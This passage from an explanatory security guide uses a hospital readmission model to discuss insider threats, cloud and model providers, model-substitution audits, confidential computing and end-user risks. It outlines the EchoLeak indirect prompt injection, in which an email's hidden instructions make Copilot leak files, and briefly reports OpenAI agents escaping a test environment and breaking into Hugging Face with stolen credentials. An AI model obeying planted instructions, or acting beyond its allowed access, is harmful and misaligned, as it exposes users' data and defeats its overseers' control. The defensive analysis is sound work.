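Protecting data against theft can also make this problem worse. If only one engineer is allowed to see the raw records, nobody else will know what is wrong with them. The hospital should give at least two people access to anything it always needs someone to understand, even though this slightly increases the risk of theft.

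### What the protections cost

Least privilege means giving each person only the access their work requires. An invented example illustrates how much this can help, with and without requiring a second person to approve copying a model. Suppose 200 people at an AI company can copy its best model, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of trying to steal it in any year.

| Arrangement | Chance of a theft within a year |
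|---|---|
| 200 people, each able to copy the model alone | 18% |
| 20 people, each able to copy the model alone | 2% |
| 20 people, with an approver who lets through 3 in 10 bad requests | 0.6% |
| 20 people, with an approver who stops every bad request unless also dishonest | 0.02% |

Cutting the number of people accounts for most of the absolute reduction in risk, and it doesn't depend on anyone being vigilant. Requiring approval reduces the risk much further if the approver actually checks. The last figure is too optimistic because it assumes that one person's dishonesty is independent of another's. Two friends might plan a theft together, or a criminal might bribe both people.

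These measures slow down ordinary work. A developer who has to request access to each dataset will lose hours waiting, and may ask for more access than necessary to avoid asking again. The contract firm may have only two developers, who would approve each other's requests so often that they would soon stop reading them. If one is ill when the model breaks, the other can't fix it because no one is there to approve the change. The hospital would need an emergency procedure that lets one person act alone, with someone else checking the log the next morning.

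Reviewing logs takes much more work than collecting them. If a monitoring program wrongly flags 1% of 1,000 honest employees each month, investigators will have to question ten innocent people a month and perhaps one real thief every few years, so they will probably get used to accepting explanations. Detailed logs also record much of how people spend their day, which staff may reasonably resent.

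Companies tend to put security off because they have to pay for it immediately and may never see the benefits. ENISA describes organisations that accept risks, sometimes very high ones, because they think an incident is unlikely, and that treat security spending as something they can always postpone.

At the leading AI companies, much of this effort goes into protecting model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model without the company's safeguards. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, identified 38 ways an attacker could obtain the weights. They defined five levels of security by the attackers each should stop, from amateurs at the first to the best-resourced states at the fifth. Insiders appear at the third level, alongside criminal gangs. RAND's advice included keeping all copies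 on a few closely watched systems, giving fewer people access and setting up an insider-threat programme.

Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it had introduced more than 100 security controls for its new model, Claude Opus 4. Access to the weights now required authorisation from two people, and employees' computers could run only approved software. But the standard it was trying to meet did not cover "sophisticated insiders", roughly meaning employees who had or could request access to systems that process the weights, and who were therefore best placed to steal them. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had moved some of its technology onto computers without internet access, limited which staff could know about certain projects, and put fingerprint scanners on some rooms.

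Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. Copying it out at one megabyte per second would take about 23 days, which gives the company time to notice.

That limit would do nothing against a theft like Ding's, because a thousand one-megabyte PDFs would get through in 17 minutes. It wouldn't protect the hospital's model either, because a simple readmission model might consist of 50 numbers, which a developer could write on paper. The hospital should worry more about the patient records.

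Strict limits on access can also hamper safety work, since researchers who study how a model works internally need its weights. A company that gives access only to the people who build its products may be harder to steal from, but it will have fewer people looking for problems.

### Leaks and legitimate disclosure

Protections against insiders usually treat any unapproved transfer of information as a threat. This is a problem when a developer shares information because doing so may keep other people safe.

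OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they had helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment in July and used stolen credentials to enter its servers. According to *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals and said they concerned the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

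CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that a thorough investigation found the three fired researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the company called this a breach of trust. OpenAI added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details of what the researchers had done.

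The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator the company had brought in to investigate the break-in, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, and warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak freely.

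OpenAI had faced similar disputes before. In 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers, one of them on a safety team. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote that June that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns about risks.

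The public evidence doesn't show who is right about the October dismissals. Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can have a legitimate reason to talk to an evaluator and still send it a document they weren't allowed to share. To judge the case, an outsider would need to see the policy, the messages and METR's terms of work. It would also help to know whether OpenAI had punished other employees for sharing similar material.

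A log can't show whether an employee was stealing or giving a warning, since both may appear as one file sent to one outside address. The surrounding facts are more useful. Ding's case is easy to judge because he disguised the files, sent them to himself, lied about them and was building a competing business. Korbak, by his own account, was talking to an investigator whom his employer had invited. Concealment isn't always a sign of bad intent, since an employee who expects to be punished for a warning also has a reason to hide it.

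Part of the difficulty comes from the ISO definition of risk, which covers only harm to the organisation. A truthful report that a model is dangerous can drive away a company's customers and lead to lawsuits, so it counts as a threat under that definition. If the threat model also lists harm to patients or the public, the same report can count as a protection, and the team then has to weigh the two effects.

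Suppose an engineer at the contract developer finds that the readmission model misses half of the high-risk patients from one poor district, and the hospital's project manager wants to wait until after the annual budget before acting. The engineer could send a health regulator the error rates for each district, which would reveal the problem without identifying anyone. Sending the patients' full records would breach their confidentiality, even if the engineer had good reasons. Neither a rule based only on motive nor a ban on all outside contact would allow the first disclosure while forbidding the second.

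The hospital can avoid much of this by writing the rules before anyone needs them. It could name the regulator and an independent evaluator as permitted recipients, and allow engineers to send them error rates and test results without a manager's approval. Patient records and passwords would need a second person's approval, as they do for any other purpose. The OpenAI dispute suggests naming the recipient isn't enough, because METR was apparently an approved contact and the two sides still disagreed about what happened.

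A dishonest engineer could use such a channel to get confidential results out of the hospital, though there is little profit in sending them to a regulator. A more serious problem is that the hospital writes the list and could leave off anyone likely to criticise it. It should therefore agree the list with the partner hospitals, whose patients also bear the risk. Someone outside the project should decide any dispute over a disclosure, because the manager whose model failed has an interest in calling the disclosure a leak.

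## Cloud providers and model providers

The contract developer trains the readmission model on rented computers, so the company that owns them could in principle access everything the developer can. The project has no model provider yet, but it would have one if the hospital used a language model trained by another company to draft discharge letters.

One company can be both a cloud provider and a model provider. Google rents out computers, runs a platform (Vertex AI) where customers train and run their own models, and sells access to its Gemini models. Several companies can also be involved in providing a single model. If the hospital chose Qwen, a language model that Alibaba trained, the model might run on a smaller firm's computers, and the hospital might reach it through an intermediary such as OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many hosts.

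A model provider that only supplies a model file could have hidden a backdoor in it, even though the provider never sees patient records. A host that only rents out computers handles those records every day but had no part in training the model. A company with both roles could plant a backdoor or misuse the records.

### Who has to do what

Cloud companies describe security as a "shared responsibility" between themselves and their customers. Microsoft splits an AI system into three layers. The platform is the model and the computers it runs on, the application is the program people open, and usage covers who may log in and what they do with the answers. Each security duty generally falls to whoever performs the task, and who performs it depends on what the customer rents. In the table, "hospital" includes its contract developer.

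| Task | Rented machines | Training platform | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding the hardware and keeping customers apart | Host | Host | Provider |
| Updating the operating system and AI software | Hospital | Mostly host | Provider |
| Choosing the training data and testing the model | Hospital | Hospital, with the host's tools | Provider; the hospital tests it on its own patients |
| Securing the program that shows results to nurses | Hospital | Hospital | Provider, if the program comes with the model |
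| Managing accounts, deciding which records go in, training nurses | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital |

Microsoft, which sells finished AI products, advises organisations to start with such products and to build their own models only if they have deep expertise. This is sensible advice for a small hospital. The drawback is that the hospital can check whether its own staff installed last month's updates, but it mostly has to trust a provider's claim to have done so.

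The table divides the work between customer and provider, but some failures involve both. With the link that exposed Microsoft's 38 terabytes of data, the customer's mistake was a bad setting, and the provider's was having no central list of such links.

### What the provider can see

The hospital can encrypt its records while they are being sent to the host and while they are stored on its disks. But a processor normally has to work on readable data, so the records are exposed while the model processes them. The hospital's software runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares real hardware with other customers' machines. Whoever controls the software that runs the virtual machine could copy its memory, including the patient records and the model's parameters.

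When customers use a finished model, the provider receives every request in readable form and may store it. The disputes over mathematicians' and biologists' unpublished work began with customers who had put their drafts into such products. *Here is a GIFT* (2026), which proposes a way of isolating users of one language model service from one another, describes whether customers can fully trust the provider and its systems as a legitimate concern. Security teams can plan for snooping without evidence of it, and they often assume that a host is honest-but-curious.

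The simplest protection is to send the provider less data. The readmission model needs a patient's age and earlier admissions but not a name, so the hospital can replace names with numbers and keep the list matching them on its own computers. This works less well for discharge letters, because a letter about a rare disease in a small town may identify the patient even without a name.

### Reaching another customer's model

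A host has to keep its customers apart, and a flaw in Vertex AI shows how that can fail. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle*, by the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how an outsider could replace a model while its owner was uploading it:

1. Google's software library put uploads in a storage folder whose default name came from the customer's project name and region. Project names are often public, so an attacker could guess the folder's name and create it first.
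2. The library checked whether the folder existed but not who owned it. It then sent the customer's model to the attacker.
3. A program belonging to the attacker swapped the file. In Unit 42's test, this took 1.4 seconds, and Google's system collected the file about a second later.
4. When the customer put the model into use, the file ran the attacker's code on Google's servers.

In the test, the code stole a login token that gave access to other models in the same Google-managed project. It could also list the names of the customer's database tables.

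Unit 42 reported the flaw on 5 March 2026, and Google released fixes on 31 March and 15 April. The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026) reports that Unit 42 saw no sign of its use in a real attack. The attack worked only if the default folder did not exist yet and the customer had not named a different one, but The Hacker News notes that new projects often lack the folder.

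This case also involves more than one party in the responsibility table. Google wrote the faulty library, but it runs on the customer's side, so the fix protects only customers who install it. Someone on the hospital's project has to be responsible for installing it. The developer could also compare a hash of the stored file with a hash of the original before putting the model into use.

Shared AI platforms may be especially prone to such flaws. The security company Wiz found failures in the separation between customers at SAP, Hugging Face and Replicate. SC Media quotes Wiz as explaining that letting customers run their own models is equivalent to letting them run any code they like. Flaws in the software around the model can also expose customers' data. SecurityWeek's *Data Exposure Flaws Threaten Dify AI Platform Used by 1 Million Apps* describes four flaws in Dify, a platform for building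 AI applications, that let attackers read private chats from other customers' applications and preview their documents.

A hospital that ran the model on its own servers would avoid the risk from other cloud customers, but it would have far fewer security staff than Google, which fixed the Vertex flaw within six weeks. Moving out of the cloud could easily make the hospital less secure.

A customer's systems can also harm a provider. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, according to METR's August 2026 investigation.

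### When the service stops

On 20 October 2025, an Amazon Web Services outage in northern Virginia took about 15 hours to resolve fully. According to Amazon, two copies of an automated program interfered with each other and erased the network address of a database service that many other Amazon services depended on. Services including Snapchat, the messaging app Signal and the AI search engine Perplexity stopped working for part of that time.

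A host that promises 99.9% availability can be down for about 45 minutes a month. A 15-hour outage far exceeds that limit, but the host usually compensates the customer with a credit on its bill, which doesn't help patients who went home without a follow-up call.

The hospital can prepare for this quite cheaply. Most of the patient data the model needs is already in the records the night before discharge. If the developer runs the model every night and saves the flags on a computer in each ward, the nurses will have a list that is at most a day old. A second cloud host would also help, as long as it doesn't rent its computers from the first.

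A supplier can also shut down permanently. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers of access to well-known language models. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of them, and four had closed by the time the researchers finished writing. An established provider is much less likely to shut down, but it can still raise its prices or retire the model version a customer relies on.

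ENISA says that vendor lock-in is not necessarily a cybersecurity threat, though the lack of a backup can hamper operations. The disruption depends on what the hospital can take with it when it leaves a provider. It could take the readmission model, which is a small file that would run on a laptop. It would lose access to a language model available only through the provider's service, and might also lose any work it had done to adapt that model to its own letters. Another company's model might write good letters, but the hospital would have to test it from scratch.

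### Which model is answering?

A customer who pays for a large language model sees only the text that comes back. The provider could save money by answering with a smaller model, or with a "quantised" copy that stores each parameter less precisely and so needs less memory. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested whether customers could detect such substitutions.

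The obvious checks did badly. Asking the model its name usually reveals the model family but not the size, and a hidden instruction can often make it give another name. A program trained to recognise writing style told different model families apart about 98% of the time, but did no better than guessing at telling a model from its quantised copy. Exam scores hardly differed either, with one large model getting 78.2% on a broad knowledge test and its quantised copy getting 77.8%.

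A customer can't check which model a provider is serving by running the official model on their own computer and comparing the answers word for word, because the same model produces different text on different hardware and software. A statistical comparison of many answers can do better, but the test that Cai and colleagues tried was no better than chance when the provider substituted a quantised copy in only 20% of cases. A dishonest provider can also watch for test questions and send them to the real model, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns.

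Crude substitution is easier to find. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 models sold by three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% on medical exam questions through Google's own service, but only about 37% through the resellers. The researchers caution that such checks support a suspicion of substitution but don't prove it. Whatever the reason, a hospital that bought cheap access from one of these resellers would have had a much worse model than it thought.

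Legitimate hosts also change their models without telling customers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 models from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Two said they could not share details, and one of those, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly.

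Most of these changes were probably harmless, but some are not deliberate company policy. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates altered the standing instructions of Grok, the chatbot on X. The paper also presents a way to detect changes at about a thirtieth of the cost of alternatives. The researchers tried it on 131 services.

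An alarm of this kind shows that something has changed, but not that the customer is getting a worse model. It also can't detect the wrong model if the provider delivered it from the first day.

**Checking against the original.** *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses a problem that had spoiled earlier tests. Honest hosts run the same model with different settings, which tend to shift all the answers a little. A host that substitutes another model for some requests produces a few answers that look strange even after allowing for that shift.

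The auditor needs a copy of the genuine model. It assigns a probability to every token in an answer, and the less probable a token is, the higher its "surprisal". The auditor adds up the surprisal of the whole answer and compares it with what the genuine model would typically produce:

*z* = (actual surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

If an answer's surprisal is 30 above the expected total and the standard deviation is 8, *z* is 3.75. The auditor first adjusts the assumed temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, until the scores of all the answers are centred around zero. The auditor then counts as strange the answers that still score above 3.

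The limit for that count comes from simulated audits of the genuine model under 16 to 19 combinations of settings that an honest host might use. Suppose the limit is four because, under every combination, at least 95% of the simulated audits find four or fewer strange answers. If a host uses a cheaper model for 20 of 200 requests, and a third of those 20 answers look strange, the auditor will find about seven and raise the alarm.

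The researchers tested this on two models, Qwen and Gemma, with several possible substitutes. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the test detected the substitute at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and settings. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes of computing on a powerful machine. Two older methods detected nothing at 10% substitution after they were adjusted to tolerate differences that arise without substitution, but the researchers used their own adaptations of those methods.

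The test missed some substitutions. When the substitute was the previous version of Qwen from the developer's own platform and requests used ordinary settings, the test never caught it at 10% substitution and caught it only 7% of the time at 25%. The same version from another host was much easier to catch, which suggests that the results depend on details customers can't see.

False alarms were rare across 26 services that the researchers considered honest, though they relied partly on the hosts' own documentation and can't be certain of this. The highest false alarm rate was 6.9%. At that rate, a customer who ran such an audit every month would have a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so a single alarm is a reason to repeat the test rather than cancel the contract.

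None of this works for a model whose provider keeps the parameters secret, because the auditor has no original to compare against. Most of the best-known commercial models have secret parameters.

The hospital is in a much better position with its own readmission model because it has the original. Every week, the developer can run the records of 50 past patients through both the hosted version and a local copy. A simple model gives the same result each time, so any difference larger than a rounding error means someone has changed something. The test records should look like ordinary cases and vary from week to week so that the host can't recognise them.

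### Confidential computing

Confidential computing uses special hardware to keep data unreadable to the host even while a program is working on it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the main parts. For the hospital, it would work like this:

1. **Protected memory.** The processor encrypts the memory of the hospital's virtual machine with keys that the host's software never has. Recent Nvidia AI chips extend the protection to the graphics processor (GPU), which does most of the work for large models, and to the connection between the two.
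2. **Measurement.** When the machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. If anyone has altered that software, the hash will be different.
3. **Signature.** The chip signs the hash with a secret key whose authenticity the hospital can check with the manufacturer. The signed statement is called an attestation.
4. **Release of the data key.** The patient records are still encrypted at this point, and the hospital has the key. A computer under the hospital's control checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one, and sends the key only if both are right.

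A host administrator who copied the memory would then get only scrambled data. If the administrator added spyware to the protected software, the software's hash would change and the hospital would withhold its key.

The speed penalty is fairly small. Cai and colleagues ran a language model with 8 billion parameters on one Nvidia chip. With 64 requests at once, the protection reduced total output by less than 3%, though the first word of each answer took 16% longer to appear. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, cites a slowdown of under 7% for a model of that size and almost none for a much larger one. Google's cloud already rents out such machines, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026).

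The same method could largely settle whether a provider is using the right model, if the measurement includes the model's parameters. Cai and colleagues consider it the most robust defence against substitution. Even a company that keeps its model secret could publish the hash, because nobody can work out the parameters from it. Customers could then see that the model had not changed, but they would still have to trust the company about which model the hash belonged to.

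A correct hash also doesn't make a program safe. If the developer's code writes patient names into a log that the host can read, the hardware will still attest that this is the code the hospital approved. The hospital therefore needs someone to inspect the software and work out the expected hash, and to do both again after every update. Even with these checks, the host can switch the machine off.

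In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on this kind of protection, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail requires the attacker to place a small, cheap device between a memory chip and the motherboard and to take over the operating system. Battering RAM and WireTap worked only with an older type of memory, but TEE.fail works with the current type. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that TEE.fail also breaks the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips. Someone who can fake an attestation can pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one, and the hospital would then send that machine the key.

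The processor makers replied that their guarantees don't cover physical access. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the new research does not change its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix for the same reason.

This position is consistent, but it leaves a gap for cloud customers. They buy the protection largely because they don't want to trust the host, which is the one party that always has physical access to the machines. The protection is still useful against a hacker who breaks into the host's management software from abroad, or an administrator who works remotely. It is much weaker against a host willing to open its own servers, although such a host would need the cooperation of technicians who might reveal what it did.

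A later attack, Fabricked, is harder for AMD to dismiss. According to Tom's Hardware, it lets a malicious host read protected memory and forge attestations by tampering with the software that starts the machine. Under AMD's own threat model, customers should not have to trust that software, because cloud providers control it.

The hospital should probably use confidential computing if its host offers it at a reasonable price, since its small model would slow down only slightly. It should still remove patients' names before uploading anything, because this protects them even if the hardware fails.

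## End users

The nurses can't see the host's servers or the model's code, but the model helps patients only if nurses use its flags well. ENISA would call the nurses end users, a term it defines in two ways. Its main text defines end users as the people and companies that use AI systems, including "consumers and the general public". The annex that describes each asset limits the term to people "inside an organization" who use and benefit from the results. A separate entry for "service consumers / model users" covers those who rely on ready-made models.

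Suppose the hospital adds an app that shows discharged patients their risk of readmission. The wider definition would put patients who use the app in the same entry as the nurses, even though the hospital can train nurses and tell them how to use the flags but has much less control over what patients do. The wider definition also conflicts with ENISA's life cycle, in which end users help to set the model's goal and explore the data, since the general public does neither of these things.

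Under the narrower definition, the entry doesn't cover the patients. They might count as service consumers, but the annex doesn't specify whether that group includes private individuals, and gives the group a role only in maintenance and review. A team using the annex could easily plan for a nurse who misreads a flag but overlook a patient who sees a low risk on a phone and stops taking their tablets. It could also overlook an outsider who opens an account in the app to attack the model.

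The hospital should probably use the wider definition and list staff and outside users separately. Patients who are scored by the model but never open the app are not users under either definition, although they may have the most to lose.

### Mistakes in using the model

A flag is easy to misread. Suppose the hospital discharges 1,000 patients and 120 of them return within a month. The model flags 150 patients, of whom 60 return. The other 60 readmissions come from the 850 unflagged patients, so a nurse who assumes unflagged patients are safe will miss half of all readmissions. Most flagged patients don't return, and a nurse who notices this may start to ignore the flags. It would help if the screen showed that about 4 in 10 flagged patients return, and about 1 in 14 of the others.

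The model's scores can also mislead when someone uses them for a decision it wasn't built for. If beds are short, a manager might send the patients with the lowest scores home early. But the training data describes patients whom doctors had already judged ready to leave, so it contains very little about people who leave too soon. ENISA attributes this kind of misuse mainly to a lack of expertise, but notes that AI experts do it too.

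Users can make the model worse, because some of what they enter becomes training data. Suppose nurses discover that ticking "lives alone" is often enough to produce a flag. They start ticking it for any patient they are worried about, including some who live with family, because a flag gets the patient a follow-up call. When the model is retrained on these records, its estimates for people who really do live alone become less accurate, because "lives alone" now partly means "a nurse was worried". The hospital could prevent this by giving nurses a button that orders a call without a flag.

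ENISA calls this "de-training" the model and lists it under "nefarious activity", although most of that entry is about users who don't understand the model. A security team that took the heading literally would look for deliberate sabotage rather than misunderstanding.

Nurses who enter everything correctly can cause a similar problem. Suppose that 40 of 100 flagged heart patients would be readmitted without a follow-up call, and that calls prevent 20 of these readmissions. The new records show a readmission rate of 20%, so a model retrained on them may stop flagging such patients. If it does, the calls stop and the rate goes back up to 40%. To avoid this, the hospital has to record who received a call so that the developer can allow for its effect.

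### Leaks through unapproved tools

A nurse rushing to finish a dozen discharge letters at the end of a shift might paste a patient's notes into a free chatbot and ask for a plain-language version. The notes then go to a company that has no contract with the hospital. Security specialists call the use of AI tools without the employer's approval "shadow AI". Unlike the mathematicians and biologists who risked their own work by putting unpublished drafts into chatbots, the nurse is risking the patient's privacy.

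In the best-known early case, Samsung employees pasted company source code into ChatGPT in 2023. Many companies responded to incidents like this with bans, according to *Shadow AI Data Exfiltration Crisis Worsens Despite Industry Bans*. Later measurements suggest that the bans had limited success. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on their work devices, up from 15% a year earlier. Of the people using AI services on these devices, 67% did so through non-corporate accounts. Source code was the material they most often submitted in breach of company rules.

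Netskope, which sells software for monitoring such use, puts the share of AI users with personal accounts at 47%, down from 78% a year earlier. The two companies have different customers and probably count differently, but both report a fall.

The average organisation in Netskope's data had 223 violations of its data rules a month, committed by about 3% of its AI users. Violations had doubled in a year, while the number of prompts had risen sixfold. Netskope, which sells detection software and so has a reason to prefer this explanation, suspects that many violations go undetected because half of organisations have no enforceable rules on what data may go into AI tools. Violations may also have risen more slowly than prompts because people became more careful, or because most of the extra prompts were harmless.

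The consequences are harder to measure. According to the law firm Baker Donelson, the share of incidents involving shadow AI rose from 20% to 43% in IBM's 2026 study of data breaches, with an average cost of $5.39 million. But an incident can involve shadow AI without an employee's chatbot having caused the breach.

HRD's *Personal AI use at work poses new governance risks for HR* recommends providing approved tools rather than relying on bans, which lead people to hide their use. Netskope's figures fit this advice, since the share of people using employer-managed accounts rose from 25% to 62% while personal use fell. But 9% of users now switch between the two kinds of account, up from 4%, which Netskope takes as a sign that the approved tools are less convenient or lack features. Tired nurses will keep using a free tool that needs no login if the hospital's approved one needs three.

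Blocking the most popular tools would address much of the problem. Harmonic Security's *What 22 Million Enterprise AI Prompts Reveal About Shadow AI in 2025* attributes 92.6% of the exposure of sensitive data to six applications. Nurses could still use AI tools on their own phones, and neither the hospital's filters nor most of these surveys would detect that use.

### Instructions hidden in an email

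A user can lose data without making any mistake. A language model receives the user's question, the developer's instructions and any documents the program looks up as one stream of text. It cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions to follow and which are material to read. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document that the model is likely to read, and the model follows them.

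In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a case study named after the flaw, describe how an attack would work. In outline:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like ordinary business text but contains instructions for Copilot.
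2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts confidential details from the files into a web address in its answer.
4. The program that displays the answer contacts this address automatically, which delivers the details to the attacker.

The employee doesn't have to click on anything or even open the email. Microsoft had filters meant to stop such attacks, but researchers at Aim Security found ways past them. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published the details in June, and said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

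Reddy and Gujral call this the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a product in use, which slightly overstates it if only researchers ever used it. The weakness wasn't new. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, says similar attacks had already turned up in a dozen products. He explains that they become possible whenever a system can access private data, reads text an attacker can influence and can send data out.

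The hospital can prevent the theft by removing any one of these conditions. An assistant that drafts discharge letters needs patient records, and it may need referral letters that arrive by email from outside doctors. It probably doesn't need to load anything from the internet, so the hospital can block that. The hospital could instead keep outside emails away from the assistant, but then a nurse would have to copy over anything useful in them. Reddy and Gujral acknowledge the same drawback when they suggest separating outside messages from internal files.

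BeyondMachines' *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot AI called EchoLeak enabled data exfiltration* advises readers to delete and report content that looks like odd instructions. This advice might occasionally help, but the attacker writes the email to look normal, and Copilot can read it before the employee does.

### Copying a model through its answers

Users can also be attackers, and they can copy a very simple model from its answers using only arithmetic. In logistic regression, each fact about a patient adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the predicted risk. Suppose a nurse enters an invented patient and gets a risk of 20%, then changes "lives alone" from no to yes and gets 25%. The log-odds rise from −1.39 to −1.10, so the parameter for living alone is about 0.29. If the model consists of 50 numbers, 50 such queries can recover them all,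 apart from rounding errors. Copying is much slower if users see only a flag instead of a percentage. The hospital doesn't sell its model, so it would lose little from a copy.

A large language model has far too many parameters for an attacker to work out their values by querying it, but the attacker can still copy much of what the model does through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. The attacker writes thousands or millions of prompts that call for a particular skill, such as programming, collects the answers and trains a different model to produce similar ones. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but they object when competitors distil their models.

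Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through over 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

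That is only about 700 exchanges per account. According to Lawfare, Anthropic attributes a later campaign to operators affiliated with Alibaba, who conducted 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. This is about 26 exchanges a day for each account, which an ordinary programmer could easily reach. Single prompts can look just as innocent. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which becomes suspicious only when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations.

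Anthropic says it identified the companies from technical data about the requests, sometimes with help from other firms. But it competes with the companies it accuses and cites the campaigns as a reason to limit AI chip exports. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. Fortune (2026) raises the question of where "industry standard practice begins".

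In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of the same thing in a joint advisory. The advisory makes the general accusation more credible, although the agencies were careless with some details. They say DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until late September 2025.

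The three agencies advise AI companies to watch for signs such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. They also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive, which could hurt honest customers. If the hospital drafts thousands of discharge letters in the same format, its requests will be numerous, repetitive and narrow, like those of a copier. A provider that wrongly suspected the hospital of copying could make the letters slightly worse without telling anyone, and the hospital would find this as hard to prove as a secret switch to a cheaper model.

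Closing accounts doesn't stop a company from buying other people's conversations with the model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes this route as harder to stop than questioning the model directly. A hospital that bought cheap access from an unofficial reseller could end up supplying training data that includes its patients' details.

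### Are users the weakest link?

Security advice often treats users as the weakest link in a system. Decarne, in *The attack surface is scaling*, an article for the security company Mimecast, calls "human-driven vulnerabilities" the most persistent risk. The argument behind this view seems to be:

1. Attackers choose the easiest way into a system.
2. The easiest way in is usually through its users.
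3. So an organisation gains most by making its users more careful.

The usual evidence for the second step is Verizon's finding that 62% of breaches had a "human element", but this category is very broad. DomainTools reproduces the breakdown from Verizon's 2025 report, in which 32% of breaches involved the abuse of passwords or other login details, 23% involved manipulating people, 14% involved errors and 7% involved someone interacting with malware. Some breaches fall into more than one group. Password abuse doesn't always result from a user's carelessness, since a nurse's password can leak from a badly protected server. Errors don't always come from end users either. For example, AI researchers exposed 38 terabytes of Microsoft's data while sharing their own models.

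Verizon also found that attackers most often got in through software flaws, at 31%, compared with 16% for phishing and 13% for abused login details. In healthcare, the figures were 20%, 14% and 11%. The ranking leaves out breaches that insiders caused through error or misuse, so it understates the part people play. Even so, it gives little support to the claim that attackers usually get in through users. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers already exploit, and nurses can't install the missing updates.

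The third step would be doubtful even if the second were true. CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* argues that technical measures alone can't replace the protection that training provides. Training may well reduce mistakes, but an attacker often needs only one. Netskope found that 87 in every 10,000 users clicked on a phishing link each month. The table applies this rate to a hospital with 1,000 staff, assuming that all are equally likely to click and that they act independently.

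| Effect of training | Expected clicks a month | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| Halves the rate | 4 | 99% |
| Cuts the rate by nine-tenths | 1 | 58% |

Even with the most successful training in the table, someone at the hospital still clicks on a phishing email in most months. Attackers can also switch from email to phone calls or text messages. In the simulated attacks that Verizon examined, these had a typical success rate 40% higher than email.

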